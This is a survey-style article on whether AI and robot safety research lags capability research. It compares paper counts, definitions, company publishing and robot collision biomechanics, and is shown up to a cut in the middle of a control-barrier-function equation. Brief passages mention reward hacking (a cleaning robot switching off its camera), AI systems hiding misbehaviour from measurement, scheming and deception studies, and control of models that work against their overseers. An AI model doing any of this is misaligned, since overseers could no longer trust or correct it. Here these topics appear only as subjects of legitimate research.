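# Research effort on safety and on capability in robotics and AI

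## What counts as safety research, and three meanings of "lag"

In artificial intelligence (AI) and robotics, capability research is meant to make systems do more, or do it faster or more cheaply. Safety research is meant to prevent those systems from causing harm. Many people who work in these fields or follow them closely believe that safety research lags behind capability research.

The belief comes in several versions. Stanford HAI's yearly *AI Index report* for 2026 says governance frameworks and evaluation methods are struggling to keep pace with the technology. In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind) signed a statement warning that AI abilities could soon grow faster than people's capacity "to understand or control the resulting systems", as quoted in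 Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming*. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, Anthropic has argued that the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development so that research on controlling AI can keep up. Only Anthropic's version is directly about research. The Stanford report is about institutions and measurement, and the employees' statement is about control, which could fail even in a well-funded field.

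### Where the field begins and ends

Most AI safety work falls under a few headings. Alignment researchers try to get a system to pursue what its developers or users intend. Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a trained model so that people can explain or check its behaviour. Robustness researchers try to keep a system working when someone tampers with its inputs or when those inputs differ from its training data. Others evaluate dangerous abilities, for example by testing whether a model could help an amateur produce a pathogen.

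*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces AI safety back to philosophical writing on existential risk, meaning a catastrophe from which humanity could not recover. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) turned those worries into five technical problems, illustrated with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it that vases matter (negative side effects). It might switch off its camera so that it sees no mess (reward hacking). It might face more judgement calls than its owner has time to check (scalable oversight), or try a wet mop on an electrical socket while learning (safe exploration). It might fail on a factory floor after training in an office (robustness to distributional shift).

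Later lists are broader. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) divides the technical work into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and controlling systems after deployment. The last category includes making economic and security infrastructure more resilient.

Counting safety research requires a definition of it. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks research trends, found no authoritative one, so it wrote its own, which covers research on ensuring that AI systems "effectively perform their intended functions with minimal adverse side effects" in real-world conditions. This includes work on robustness, explainability and unwanted bias, but excludes most privacy research and general improvements in accuracy, even though accuracy has some bearing on robustness. ETO says that its definition is deliberately broad and that its numbers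 are estimates.

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) defines safety much more narrowly, as aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. Work on the robustness of an ordinary image classifier counts as reliability, and work on social bias in a language model counts as ethics unless the paper treats it mainly as a frontier-safety problem. Silva and Oduro took this boundary from the frontier developers' own safety frameworks in order to criticise it. They argue that it determines whose harm counts as catastrophe and whose counts as mere bias. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) limits safety to unintended harm in settings without an adversary, so defences against deliberate manipulation belong to security, although ETO's definition of safety covers malicious inputs and Silva and Oduro's covers misuse. All these definitions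 are defensible, but percentages based on different ones are hard to compare.

Robot safety research grew out of machine engineering. Functional safety ensures that a machine's protective functions work when a part fails. For example, an emergency stop may run on two independent circuits, so that one broken relay cannot leave an arm moving. Research on collision limits establishes how much force and pressure a human body can take, and therefore how fast an arm may move beside a person. A moving arm's energy grows with the square of its speed (½mv²), so halving the speed cuts the energy to a quarter but slows the work. This trade-off matters most for collaborative robots, which share a workspace with people and have no fence around them. Safe control builds such limits into software. A filter checks each command and, if it would take the robot outside a set of states that engineers consider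 safe, substitutes the nearest command that keeps the robot inside that set.

Capability research in robotics covers better grasping, faster motion planning and much of learned robot control, in which a trained model replaces hand-written rules. Learned control also brings AI's problems into robotics, because engineers have no hand-written rules to inspect.

### Less effort, slower progress, later arrival

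People who complain that safety research lags may mean that it receives less effort than capability research, that its results improve more slowly, or that it arrives after the system is in use. Any one of these claims can be true while the other two are false.

Suppose a company sells delivery robots that share the pavement with pedestrians. One engineering team raises the robots' top speed. Another raises their safe stopping speed, the highest speed from which a robot reliably halts before hitting someone who steps out. Every robot on the street runs at the current top speed. Here are three versions of the company, with invented numbers.

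| Version | Engineers on speed / on stopping | Top speed now, and yearly gain | Safe stopping speed now, and yearly gain | What lags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought-in brakes | 10 / 2 | 10 km/h, +2 | 12 km/h, +2 | Effort |
| Head start | 6 / 6 | 10 km/h, +4 | 20 km/h, +1 | Progress |
| Late start | 6 / 6 | 10 km/h, +2 | 8 km/h, +2 | Arrival |

The company that buys its brakes needs only two engineers to work on them, because car makers have already done most of the work, and its robots can always stop in time. In the company with a head start, safe stopping speed rises a quarter as fast as top speed, but nobody is in danger until top speed overtakes it after three years and four months. From then on, the safety work is not only progressing more slowly but also arriving late. In the company with a late start, braking and speed have equal staff and equal yearly gains, but each new speed still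 reaches the street a year before the brakes can handle it, and that delay never shrinks.

Both teams in the example report their results in kilometres per hour. AI has no common scale for capability and safety, so a claim that one is progressing more slowly always depends on how each is measured. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, suggest that this difficulty of measurement could itself cause a lag. As AI systems take over more of AI research, safety may be harder to speed up than capability because it is harder to measure, particularly if a system tries to hide its misbehaviour. They propose that companies track how much automation speeds up each kind of research. They treat arrival separately, arguing that safeguards need to exist before the abilities they are meant to counter, and that the human institutions that respond to new technology may not speed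 up at all.

### Four ways to count effort

The usual units for measuring research effort are papers, money, people and compute (the computing power that developers use to train, study or run models). The safety share is safety research as a percentage of all research, with both measured in the same unit.

Papers are the easiest to count because they are public, but many safety results never appear at a conference. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 count of papers at three large machine-learning conferences, leaves out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts, where it says a large part of safety research appears. Paper counts also miss unpublished company research on both capability and safety, and they give a month's side project the same weight as three years of laboratory work.

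Spending figures include unpublished work, but organisations seldom break down their budgets by aim, and a single data centre may handle customer requests, capability experiments and safety tests on the same day. Spending also reflects prices, so one well-paid company engineer can count for more than several doctoral students who do similar work.

A headcount avoids the price problem but doesn't show how much of each person's week goes to safety, and job titles are a poor guide to that. It also becomes less informative as AI systems do more of the research. Chan and colleagues include researcher headcount and the distribution of compute among their metrics, and advise using several metrics together because none is reliable alone.

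When chips are scarce, the amount of compute a developer uses on a line of work shows what it is willing to give up for that work. But some valuable safety research needs very little compute. A proof about a robot's controller may take one person and a laptop, and in robotics generally, the large costs are often hardware, test rigs and engineers' time.

### Research that serves both aims

Suppose a laboratory has 100 projects, of which 5 are purely on safety, 75 are purely on capability and 20 serve both. Training a model to follow instructions is the standard example of work that serves both, because it makes the model more useful and less likely to do something nobody wanted. The laboratory's safety share is 5% if the mixed projects count as capability research, 25% if they count as safety research, and 15% if they are split evenly between the two.

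Measuring compute instead of counting projects also changes the figures. If each safety project uses 1 unit of compute, each mixed project 4 and each capability project 10, the laboratory uses 835 units in all. Its safety share is then 0.6% if mixed projects are excluded and about 10% if they are included. The choice of rule can also reverse a trend. If next year the laboratory runs 3 safety projects and 30 mixed ones out of 100, its safety share of projects falls from 5% to 3% without the mixed projects, but rises from 25% to 33% with them.

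Real counts differ in this way. Anthropic included figures on compute allocation in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026). Soni reported for Reuters, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, that the company counted compute that advanced safety and capability equally as capability, and called its safety figures conservative for that reason. Silva's procedure favors safety. A language model reads each title and abstract, assigns one main class, and keeps doubtful cases as safety or ethics. A later pass scores how central that concern is: 1 for a side note, 2 for a goal on a par with others, 3 for the primary goal. Papers that score 2 stay in, so the procedure can count work as safety that Anthropic's rule would count as capability. ETO judges articles partly by their presentation, and is less likely to count one that bases its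 argument on benchmark gains.

How central safety is to a paper is also hard to judge consistently. When Silva ran a second language model as a check, it agreed with the study's own model 85% of the time on whether a paper passed the centrality test. But most papers pass, so much of that agreement would arise by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and runs from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (perfect), was 0.46 for the centrality test and 0.89 for whether a paper belonged to safety or ethics at all. A different statistic, less sensitive to lopsided categories, was 0.79 for the centrality test, and a human reviewer agreed with the study's own model in 29 of 34 disputed cases. The labels are therefore usable, but they are least certain for mixed work.

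All of these rules sort research by its subject or aim, so none of them accounts for effects that differ from the aim. A method for looking inside a model may show a developer how to make the model more capable, and a better safeguard may let a company release a system it would otherwise have held back.

### Why a small share need not mean neglect

A safety share of 5%, even if everyone agreed on it, would not show that the laboratory neglects safety. That depends on how hard its safety problems are and how much work they need. If five projects are enough, a sixth adds little, but if the problems need sixty, even the generous count of 25 is far too few. In economic terms, the share is too small when moving one more project from capability to safety would prevent harm worth more than the capability given up. A percentage alone cannot establish this, so published counts that put safety at a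 few per cent of AI papers do not settle whether safety is neglected. Proposals for a fixed minimum share also need some estimate of how hard the problems are.

Shares can also be misleading when research is growing. A laboratory that goes from 100 projects to 400, and from 5 safety projects to 12, has more than doubled its safety research, but its safety share has dropped from 5% to 3%. Whether the situation has worsened depends on whether the new capability projects create new safety problems or mostly repeat old ones. More direct evidence of neglect would be a safeguard that engineers know how to build but nobody has funded, or an accident that a cheap test would have prevented.

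### The order in which technologies arrive

Concern about late arrival is older than the present AI industry. In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that it is probably impossible to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but that people can influence how fast technologies develop and perhaps in what order. He therefore proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. In biotechnology, that meant promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors while delaying biological weapons. Bostrom put superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies worth having early. He argued that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway, and that having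 it sooner could help against other threats.

In *Differential technology development* (2022), Sandbrink and colleagues turned the idea into a principle for research funders and regulators, citing the promotion of low-emission energy as a precedent. They proposed delaying technologies that raise risk and bringing forward three kinds that lower it: defences, safety technologies, and lower-risk substitutes. This requires someone to foresee a technology's effects and shift its timing, and they concluded that both are sometimes possible. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), makes the same argument under a new name.

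*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models the case for delay. In the model, a technology is either good or bad, a regulator limits its scale, and a bad technology can become good at a rate that falls, or at best stays level, as the scale grows. Waiting therefore gives the regulator time to learn which kind of technology it faces, and gives safety researchers time to work while the harms are easier to mitigate. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) assumes that alignment research has diminishing returns, so delay eventually stops helping, when another year of research removes less risk than other dangerous technologies add in that year. The same paper argues that countries are unlikely to coordinate well enough to delay every risky technology at once.

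A more basic objection is that faster progress may itself favour defence. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) models small groups as the source of danger and assumes they have the capabilities that large organisations had T years earlier. If science advances at a rate g per year, the ratio of safe to offensive capability is (s/o) × (1 + g)^T, where s and o stand for how readily science yields each kind. With a gap of 20 years, raising g from 2% to 4% lifts (1 + g)^T from about 1.5 to 2.2. The ratio still rises with g if AI gives small groups some of the newest capabilities, but not all. However, the model counts large organisations' capabilities as protection, so it leaves out the danger the employees described in their statement of July 2026, that a large developer could lose control of its own system.

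## Counting AI papers

Machine-learning researchers publish mostly at conferences, and ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS are among the most prestigious. The 2026 conference count mentioned earlier covers all 55,794 papers that these three accepted from 2019 on. Over that time, the share of accepted papers that were about safety rose from 0.3% to 8.3%. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* searched a much larger literature and put the share at only 2%. The two results mostly describe different years, so they don't contradict each other.

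### Three conferences, 2019 to 2026

For the conference count, a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, assigned each paper to one of four classes based on its title and abstract. "AI safety" covers frontier models and misalignment. The other classes are ethics and fairness; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; and general capabilities. The model then sorted the safety papers into 17 subfields and used a seven-point rubric to score how central safety was to each one. The last column of the table shows the number of other papers per safety paper.

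| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | Safety share | Other papers per safety paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 0.3% | 299 |
| 2020 | 3,669 | 26 | 0.7% | 140 |
| 2021 | 4,674 | 31 | 0.7% | 150 |
| 2022 | 4,998 | 48 | 1.0% | 103 |
| 2023 | 6,619 | 101 | 1.5% | 65 |
| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 4.2% | 23 |
| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 6.1% | 15 |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 11,979 | 999 | 8.3% | 11 |

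In 2019 there were 9 safety papers and 2,692 others, a ratio of 299 to 1. In 2026, with NeurIPS still to come, there were 999 safety papers and 10,980 others, or 11 to 1. But the difference grew from 2,683 papers to 9,981. The share, the ratio and the difference are all evidence about whether safety research lags in effort, but not about whether it progresses more slowly or arrives late.

Whether the ratio or the difference matters more depends on how many safety problems the safety papers solve and the other papers create. Nobody knows these numbers, but suppose each non-safety paper created one problem and each safety paper solved one. The backlog would then have grown by 2,683 problems in 2019 and by 9,981 in 2026, even though the ratio improved. If each safety paper solved twenty problems, the backlog would have begun to shrink in 2025.

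The 25-fold rise in the share starts from only nine papers, so it is sensitive to small errors. If the model had missed six safety papers in 2019, the rise would be 15-fold. The figures since 2023 rest on larger numbers and show the share rising by a little over two percentage points a year. Between 2023 and 2025 the conferences added 5,630 papers to their yearly total, of which 643, or about one in nine, were on safety. Safety therefore made up a larger share of the growth than of the existing field, though still a small one.

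The missing NeurIPS papers will probably not change the 2026 share much, because the three conferences have had similar shares in the past. They will add to both columns, however, so the full-year difference is likely to be well above 9,981.

The 11 to 1 ratio is also not the ratio of capability research to safety research. The "other" papers include all those classed under ethics or reliability, some of which aim to prevent harm. With only four classes, a theorem about optimisation or a model of protein folding most likely falls under general capabilities, although neither does much to make AI systems more capable in the sense that worries people.

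### What the safety papers are about, and who writes them

Interpretability is the largest subfield, with 657 of the 2,328 safety papers. Alignment training has 457, adversarial robustness (defence against deliberately misleading inputs) 298, and red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) 286. Adversarial robustness led from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Dangerous-capability evaluations, monitoring, and the study of scheming and deception had almost no papers at first and now have between 34 and 55 each.

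Some subjects that safety researchers discuss often hardly appear in the count. It includes nine papers on control, the attempt to prevent harm even from a model that works against its overseers, and five on "model organisms", models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the result. The count leaves out preprints and blog posts, so it shows only how little work on control has reached the main conferences, not how much exists.

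Safety and capability are hardest to separate in the two largest subfields, alignment training and interpretability. Excluding alignment training lowers the safety share for all eight years from 4.2% to 3.4%, and excluding interpretability as well lowers it to 2.2%. Few people would want to exclude both entirely, but the drop shows roughly how much of the safety share depends on mixed work.

Counts can also err in the opposite direction, because when a safety method succeeds, ordinary researchers adopt it and stop calling it safety. *A genealogy of AI safety*, which traces research directions through the events that marked them, gives the example of reward modelling, in which a model learns what people prefer from their judgements and then supplies the reward in training. The last separate event it records for reward modelling is from 2017, but the work continued as reinforcement learning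 from human feedback, which became a standard part of building language models. A paper that improves this method today might count as alignment training or as general capabilities, depending on how its abstract presents it. In the same history, foundations and strategy fell from 67% of the field's events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, while technical work rose to about 60%. Machine learning conferences are a natural place for technical work, so part of their growing safety share may come from this change in safety research.

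The conference team also searched the full texts for links to a list of safety organisations, programmes and funders. It found links in 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019, and in 150 (16%) of the 954 papers it could retrieve from 2026. Researchers outside the dedicated safety organisations therefore produced most of the growth. The team estimates that it missed around a tenth of the affiliations, which is far too few to change this result.

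Google DeepMind has at least one author on 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51, but each presumably led far fewer. MATS, a programme that places newcomers with experienced mentors, presumably led the most, with 48, followed by Mila, a research institute in Montreal, with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42.

The arrival of so many outsiders could mean that safety has become a normal research topic, or that authors have learned to describe ordinary reliability work in safety terms. A classifier that uses only titles and abstracts will have trouble distinguishing the two. The team considered scoring each paper's relevance to existential risk, but found that language models did this poorly and human judgements were sometimes contradictory. It concluded that funders and organisers should now focus more on the quality and relevance of safety research than on the number of papers.

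### The wider literature

ETO searched far more than three conferences. It estimated that researchers published about 30,000 articles on AI safety between 2017 and 2022, that yearly output grew by 315% over those years, and that safety made up 2% of AI research. A companion piece, ETO's *The state of global AI research*, gives the totals for comparison: about 1.2 million AI articles, with growth of 121%. (The rounded totals give 2.5%.)

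The 2% is an average over the six years from 2017 to 2022, so it doesn't show how safety's share changed during that period. The number of safety papers grew 4.15-fold while the number of AI papers overall grew 2.21-fold, so safety's share almost doubled.

ETO's next edition, *Still a drop in the bucket*, covers 2018 to 2023. It reports about 45,000 safety articles, again about 2% of AI articles. The number published per year grew by 312% over the period, with an especially big jump in 2023. The difference between the two editions' totals doesn't reliably measure growth, because their periods overlap by five years and ETO's sources take time to add recent publications. Some of the extra 15,000 articles may be older ones that the first edition missed.

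In 2026 ETO updated its figures again, to cover 2019–2024. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* gives no new worldwide share for safety, but one can estimate it from the country tables. ETO's *AI safety* lists 11,829 safety articles with American authors, 21% of the world total, and ETO lists 261,681 American articles on AI overall, 14% of the world total for AI. This implies roughly 56,000 safety articles among some 1.85 million AI articles, or about 3%. The figures for individual countries differ widely.

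| Country | Safety articles, 2019–2024 | All AI articles | Safety share | Growth in safety / in all AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 261,681 | 4.5% | 66% / 35% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 66,723 | 3.9% | 139% / 43% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 44,181 | 3.4% | 137% / 43% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 77,219 | 3.2% | 119% / 48% |
| Japan | 931 | 57,389 | 1.6% | 130% / 14% |
| China | 6,772 | 459,932 | 1.5% | 365% / 119% |
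| India | 2,327 | 186,797 | 1.2% | 1,481% / 212% |

Safety research grew faster than AI research as a whole in all seven countries. The worldwide safety share is low partly because China and India, which together publish more than a third of all AI articles, have some of the lowest safety shares. The Chinese figure calls for particular caution because these tables cover only articles with an English title or abstract, according to ETO's *Documentation*. Large companies devote a larger share of their AI articles to safety than their countries do: 9% at IBM, 7% at Microsoft and Meta, and 5% at Tencent.

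All these numbers depend on a classifier. According to ETO's *Documentation* of its corpus, staff labelled 2,806 articles by hand as relevant to safety or not. Other researchers, using the same written definition, independently labelled 256 of them and agreed with the first label 75% of the time. ETO then trained a model with the help of these labels. In testing, 73.1% of the articles that the model marked as safety really were (its precision), and it found 79.8% of those it should have found (its recall). If the same rates held for the first edition's 30,000 articles, about 22,000 would be correct and the model would have missed another 5,500. These errors would largely cancel, giving a true total of about 27,500. But ETO drew many of its labelled articles from places where safety work was likely to appear, so the rates may well be different in the literature at large.

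### Why the two counts differ

ETO defines safety much more broadly than the conference count does, which raises ETO's share. ETO counts a paper on racial bias in credit scoring as safety research, while the conference team's model would put it under ethics and fairness. But ETO also divides by a larger literature, which lowers its share. Nearly 200,000 of its AI articles, about a tenth of the total, apply AI to medicine, and few of their authors would think of submitting them to ICLR. A hospital team's paper on training a network to read scans adds to the denominator, even though nobody would expect the team to do safety research.

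From 2019 to 2024, the three conferences accepted 31,566 papers, of which 585 (1.9%) were on safety. ETO's tables imply a higher share for the same years, about 3%. The conference figure rises to 8.3% because it continues into 2025 and 2026, which ETO does not yet cover. ETO's 2% figure is based on data that end in 2023, so it does not describe the present state of the field.

Definitions can be narrower still. The "TAI" in an earlier collection, the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, stands for transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. One of its compilers called the papers by Hendrycks, a researcher known for work on robustness, very borderline and was inclined to leave them out because such work would still happen in a world where no research was motivated by the safety of transformative AI. By this test, research counts as safety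 research only if it exists because of that concern, and many of the newer conference papers from outside the safety organisations might fail.

*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* used citations to find its papers. The compiler started from about 350 safety papers, collected some 8,000 that cited at least three of them, and had Anthropic's Claude models read those that seemed clearly to be about safety. The database holds close to 4,000 papers. It probably over-represents the topics of the first 350, and it doesn't count other AI papers, so it can't show what share of AI papers are about safety. The compiler, who was new to the field, thinks that most of the papers are not substantive and that their authors wrote them to advance academic careers. This is an impression, but it concerns the papers' usefulness, which none of the counts in this section measure.

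Citations are ETO's closest measure of use. In its first edition, safety articles averaged 33 citations, against 16 for AI articles overall, and in the second they averaged 28 against 16. Part of the gap arises because American articles on any AI subject attract more citations than Chinese ones, and Americans write a larger share of safety articles than of AI articles overall. The gap is smaller within a single country. For 2019 to 2024, the averages for safety and AI articles are 48 and 34 in the United States, 36 and 22 in China, and only 38 and 34 in the United Kingdom. Other researchers therefore read safety work at least as much as they read other AI research, but citations don't show whether it has made any system safer.

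Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*, which reported on the first edition, objected that 30,000 safety papers is a lot for such a young technology, and asked how many papers on car safety anyone had written before the Model T went on sale. The comparison suggests that AI safety research started unusually early, which counters the usual complaint that safety research comes too late. It is a less convincing answer to the complaint that there is too little of it, because the 30,000 papers, counted under ETO's broad definition, include many on fairness and explainability that have little to do with the dangers people most often mean.

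### Companies and universities

The companies that build frontier models are a small part of ETO's corpus, and OpenAI barely appears in it. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five of these companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities, covering January 2020 to March 2025. They used a keyword search and then a language model to identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, or 12.5% of the total.

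This is several times the share in the other counts for similar years, and the definition explains much of the difference. Strauss and colleagues include performance benchmarks under testing and evaluation, and work that makes a model functional and helpful under alignment. Many researchers would call both capability research. The sample is also limited to leading institutions and to generative AI, so it excludes the crop-disease classifiers and traffic models that add to ETO's total.

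Safety and reliability make up a larger share of company papers (16%) than of university papers (12%), according to Strauss and colleagues. They divided each paper among institutions by authorship, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half a paper for OpenAI. Company papers are also cited far more, averaging 78 citations across all generative AI research, compared with 22 for university papers. On safety and reliability, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have more citations than any of the six universities. OpenAI's lead should be even larger, because the data seem to omit its 2022 paper on training models to follow instructions, which had about 13,000 citations.

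Company researchers concentrate on alignment and on testing and evaluation, most of which takes place before release, while university researchers do most of the work on ethics and bias. Neither group pays much attention to what happens once people are using the products. Strauss and colleagues searched for papers on medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, copyright and a few similar subjects. These made up 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. After the adjustment for authorship, companies had 8 papers on misinformation and 6 on behavioural risks such as flattery and persuasion, while universities had 53 and 16. None of the behavioural papers dealt with addiction or with users who form relationships with a chatbot, although families had by then sued one chatbot company over harm to teenagers.

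This is better evidence that safety research arrives late than the larger counts are, because it concerns harms from products already on sale. But the percentages are probably too low. The search for medical papers used words such as "hospital" and "clinician", so it would miss a paper whose abstract mentioned only patients and diagnoses. Some of the neglect may also be due to companies holding the records of how people use their systems, which outside researchers can rarely see.

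### What the companies choose to publish

In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) tried to measure how much of three frontier developers' research was about safety, using their websites. Finke counted 59 research posts by OpenAI from 2016 to 2025, 86 by Anthropic from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. A language model classified each item as safety or not from its title alone, and Finke fitted a curve to each company's safety share over time. Anthropic's share fell markedly, while OpenAI's rose and Google DeepMind's seemed to rise slightly. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company comes mostly from its output around 2023.

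The conclusion is weaker than the curves suggest. The confidence intervals for the three companies overlap or nearly do, and, as Finke points out, a post on a company's front page is not equivalent to an entry in a paper index. Anthropic's product teams may also have started to write more. A more damaging problem came up in the comments on Finke's article. The count had missed a separate site for alignment research, and Anthropic publishes many of its safety posts only there. Finke agreed and said a second version would have to include the site. Until someone recounts, the reported fall at Anthropic should carry little weight.

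Another commenter argued that extra scraping wouldn't help, because frontier developers publish very little of the research that makes their language models more capable. The commenter added that Google DeepMind may be more committed to safety than it appears from its papers, because it also publishes a lot of ordinary science that the other developers don't do. Finke had expected successful capability results to appear after a delay of perhaps six months, but the commenter replied that frontier developers rarely share them at all. Data from Strauss and colleagues give this some support, since Google DeepMind's output of public papers fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. They cite press reports that the company may be holding research back for competitive reasons.

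Secrecy of this kind can greatly distort the safety share. A developer with 20 safety projects and 80 capability projects has a real safety share of 20%. If it publishes all of the safety projects but only 10 of the capability projects, two thirds of its publications are on safety. If it publishes only 5 capability projects the next year, the published share rises to 80%, even though its researchers are doing the same work.

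Companies may hold back safety work too. Safety researchers at Google DeepMind told Finke that they found it harder than people elsewhere to get resources or permission to publish. Semafor adds that technology companies would say they build safety into their ordinary work, where it may never lead to a paper.

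## Research on robot safety

Researchers who study collisions between robots and people can measure the danger in newtons, using a dummy or a volunteer, and calculate from it how fast a robot may move. No field of AI safety has anything as exact, and this work is the strongest evidence that safety research need not lag behind capability research. Safety research on robots that take instructions in ordinary language is much newer and has produced weaker results.

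### Crash tests

In 2006 the international standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, let people work beside a robot if its tool could move no faster than 0.25 metres per second, its power could not exceed 80 watts, or its static force could not exceed 150 newtons. Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger (2009), in *Requirements for Safe Robots*, compared these limits with crash-test results and concluded that the limits had no basis in biomechanics.

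*Safety Evaluation of Physical Human-Robot Interaction via Crash-Testing* was the first report of robot crash tests by three researchers at the German Aerospace Center. At the German automobile club's crash-test centre, they drove a 14 kg arm, designed for close work with people, into a standard car-crash dummy at up to 2 m/s. Every injury measure for the head, neck and chest fell in the lowest quarter of the safest band that European car testers use. A volunteer then took blows of up to 2.7 m/s to the chest, abdomen and shoulder, and up to 1.5 m/s to the head, without injury.

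In the next tests, industrial robots weighing 54, 235 and 2,350 kg struck a simplified dummy head. The Head Injury Criterion, which car testers calculate from the head's acceleration, was about the same for the 235 kg robot as for the 2,350 kg one. Above a certain mass only the speed matters, because being hit by a huge robot at 2 m/s is much like walking briskly into a wall. Even at 3.7 m/s, the largest robot had an estimated 3.6% chance of causing a serious head injury.

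These results are less reassuring than they look, because the criterion was designed for car crashes and is insensitive to lesser injuries. Haddadin and colleagues found that a robot could break bones in the face at speeds that produce very low scores on it. Clamping the head against a hard surface is worse. In their simulations, the light arm pressed on the upper jaw with 1,200 newtons at 2 m/s and the largest robot with 23,600, while the bone breaks at about 660. Clamping is also common. In a report they cite by the United Auto Workers, an American union, most robot injuries involved a trapped body part.

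The tests also showed which protections work. In a hard blow to a head that is free to move, the force peaks and passes within 6 to 10 milliseconds, before the motors can respond. Even instant collision detection therefore made no difference, but soft padding reduces the impact. When an almost fully stretched arm slowly squeezes a trapped head, detection has time to work, and in simulation it kept the force below the breaking point. An engineer who knew only the first result might have left out collision detection.

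### From a force limit to a speed limit

Haddadin and colleagues model a free impact as two masses, the robot and the head, with a spring between them. The largest contact force is

F = v × √(K × M), where M = (m_R × m_H) / (m_R + m_H).

Here v is the speed of impact, K the stiffness of the body part, m_H the mass of the head and m_R the robot's effective mass, meaning how heavy the arm "feels" at the point of contact. To get a speed limit from a force limit, one solves for v:

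v = F / √(K × M).

Haddadin and colleagues report that the upper jaw breaks at a force of 660 N and has a stiffness of about 100,000 N/m. They also report that a robot with an effective mass of 17 kg produces 90% of the force that an infinitely heavy one would, which implies that the head weighs about 4 kg. The 14 kg arm has an effective mass of about 4 kg, so the reduced mass of the arm and head is 2 kg, and the speed at which the jaw would break is 660 / √(100,000 × 2), or about 1.5 m/s. The same calculation gives the speeds for the other robots, ignoring the breakaway tool mount on the 54 kg machine.

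| Robot's weight | Effective mass in the test | Speed at which a free blow reaches 660 N |
|---|---|---|
| 14 kg | about 4 kg | 1.5 m/s |
| 54 kg | 12 kg | 1.2 m/s |
| 235 kg | 67 kg | 1.1 m/s |
| 2,350 kg | 1,870 kg | 1.0 m/s |

A sensible limit would be lower than any of these speeds, because a bone may break at them. But at the 0.25 m/s of the 2006 standard, even the heaviest robot would exert only about 158 N on the jaw, a quarter of the breaking force. Haddadin and colleagues called the standard's limits overly stringent for blunt impacts and asked for finer distinctions. Here a cautious rule came first, and later safety research also served capability by giving engineers grounds to let some robots move faster. But it didn't justify higher speeds everywhere, because the formula assumes that the head is free to move away.

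### Where pain begins

ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification for collaborative robots, sets a test stricter than avoiding a broken jaw. If the application allows contact, an accidental touch must cause neither pain nor injury, according to *ISO/TS 15066 Explained*, a guide from the automation trade association A3. Force is proportional to speed in the formula above, so a force limit one tenth as high allows one tenth of the speed. If pain at the jaw began at 66 N (an invented figure), the heaviest robot would have to slow to 0.1 m/s.

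Researchers at the University of Mainz measured the pain thresholds of 100 healthy adults aged 18 to 66 at 29 places on the body, in a project that DGUV, the German statutory accident insurer, lists as completed in October 2014. A machine pressed on each spot with increasing force to determine the lowest pressure that the person found painful. The tests covered pinching but not blows. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* points out that the committee relied on surveys of earlier literature for blows.

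Fraunhofer IFF (2019), a German research institute, described most of the published limits as provisional. Its researchers then tested more than 100 people, using a pendulum for blows and a pressing device for pinches. The institute has since calculated new limits for all 29 body parts, meant to replace the provisional ones.

Measurements of how much contact a person can take without pain came after collaborative robots were already in use. DGUV's project description describes these robots as increasingly common in industry. The crude limits of 2006 came before the measurements but had no biomechanical evidence behind them. This gap in knowledge has been closing for more than a decade.

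Some disagreements remain. KANBrief (2014), the newsletter of a German commission on occupational safety and standards, argued that standards should classify injuries by the mechanical stress on the body, not by the resulting pain. The underlying study also found that for many kinds of strain, nobody knew which physical quantities matter most. According to Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*, Roberta Nelson Shea of the robot maker Universal Robots raised a simpler problem when she asked whether an application is acceptable if the robot is weak but handling a knife. A limit for blunt contact does not resolve this, because the danger comes from the object in the gripper.

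### Filtering a robot's commands

Engineers also need to enforce limits while the robot is moving. One way to do this is with a control barrier function, the mathematics behind the safety filters described earlier. *Beyond Terminal Constraints* (2026) lists control barrier functions among the three main tools for certifying that a controller is safe.

First, an engineer writes a function h of the robot's state that is positive inside the set of safe states (the safe set), zero at its edge and negative outside. For a wheeled robot that must stay half a metre from a person, h can simply be the distance d minus 0.5. Second, the engineer limits how fast h may fall:

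dh/dt ≥ −a × h,

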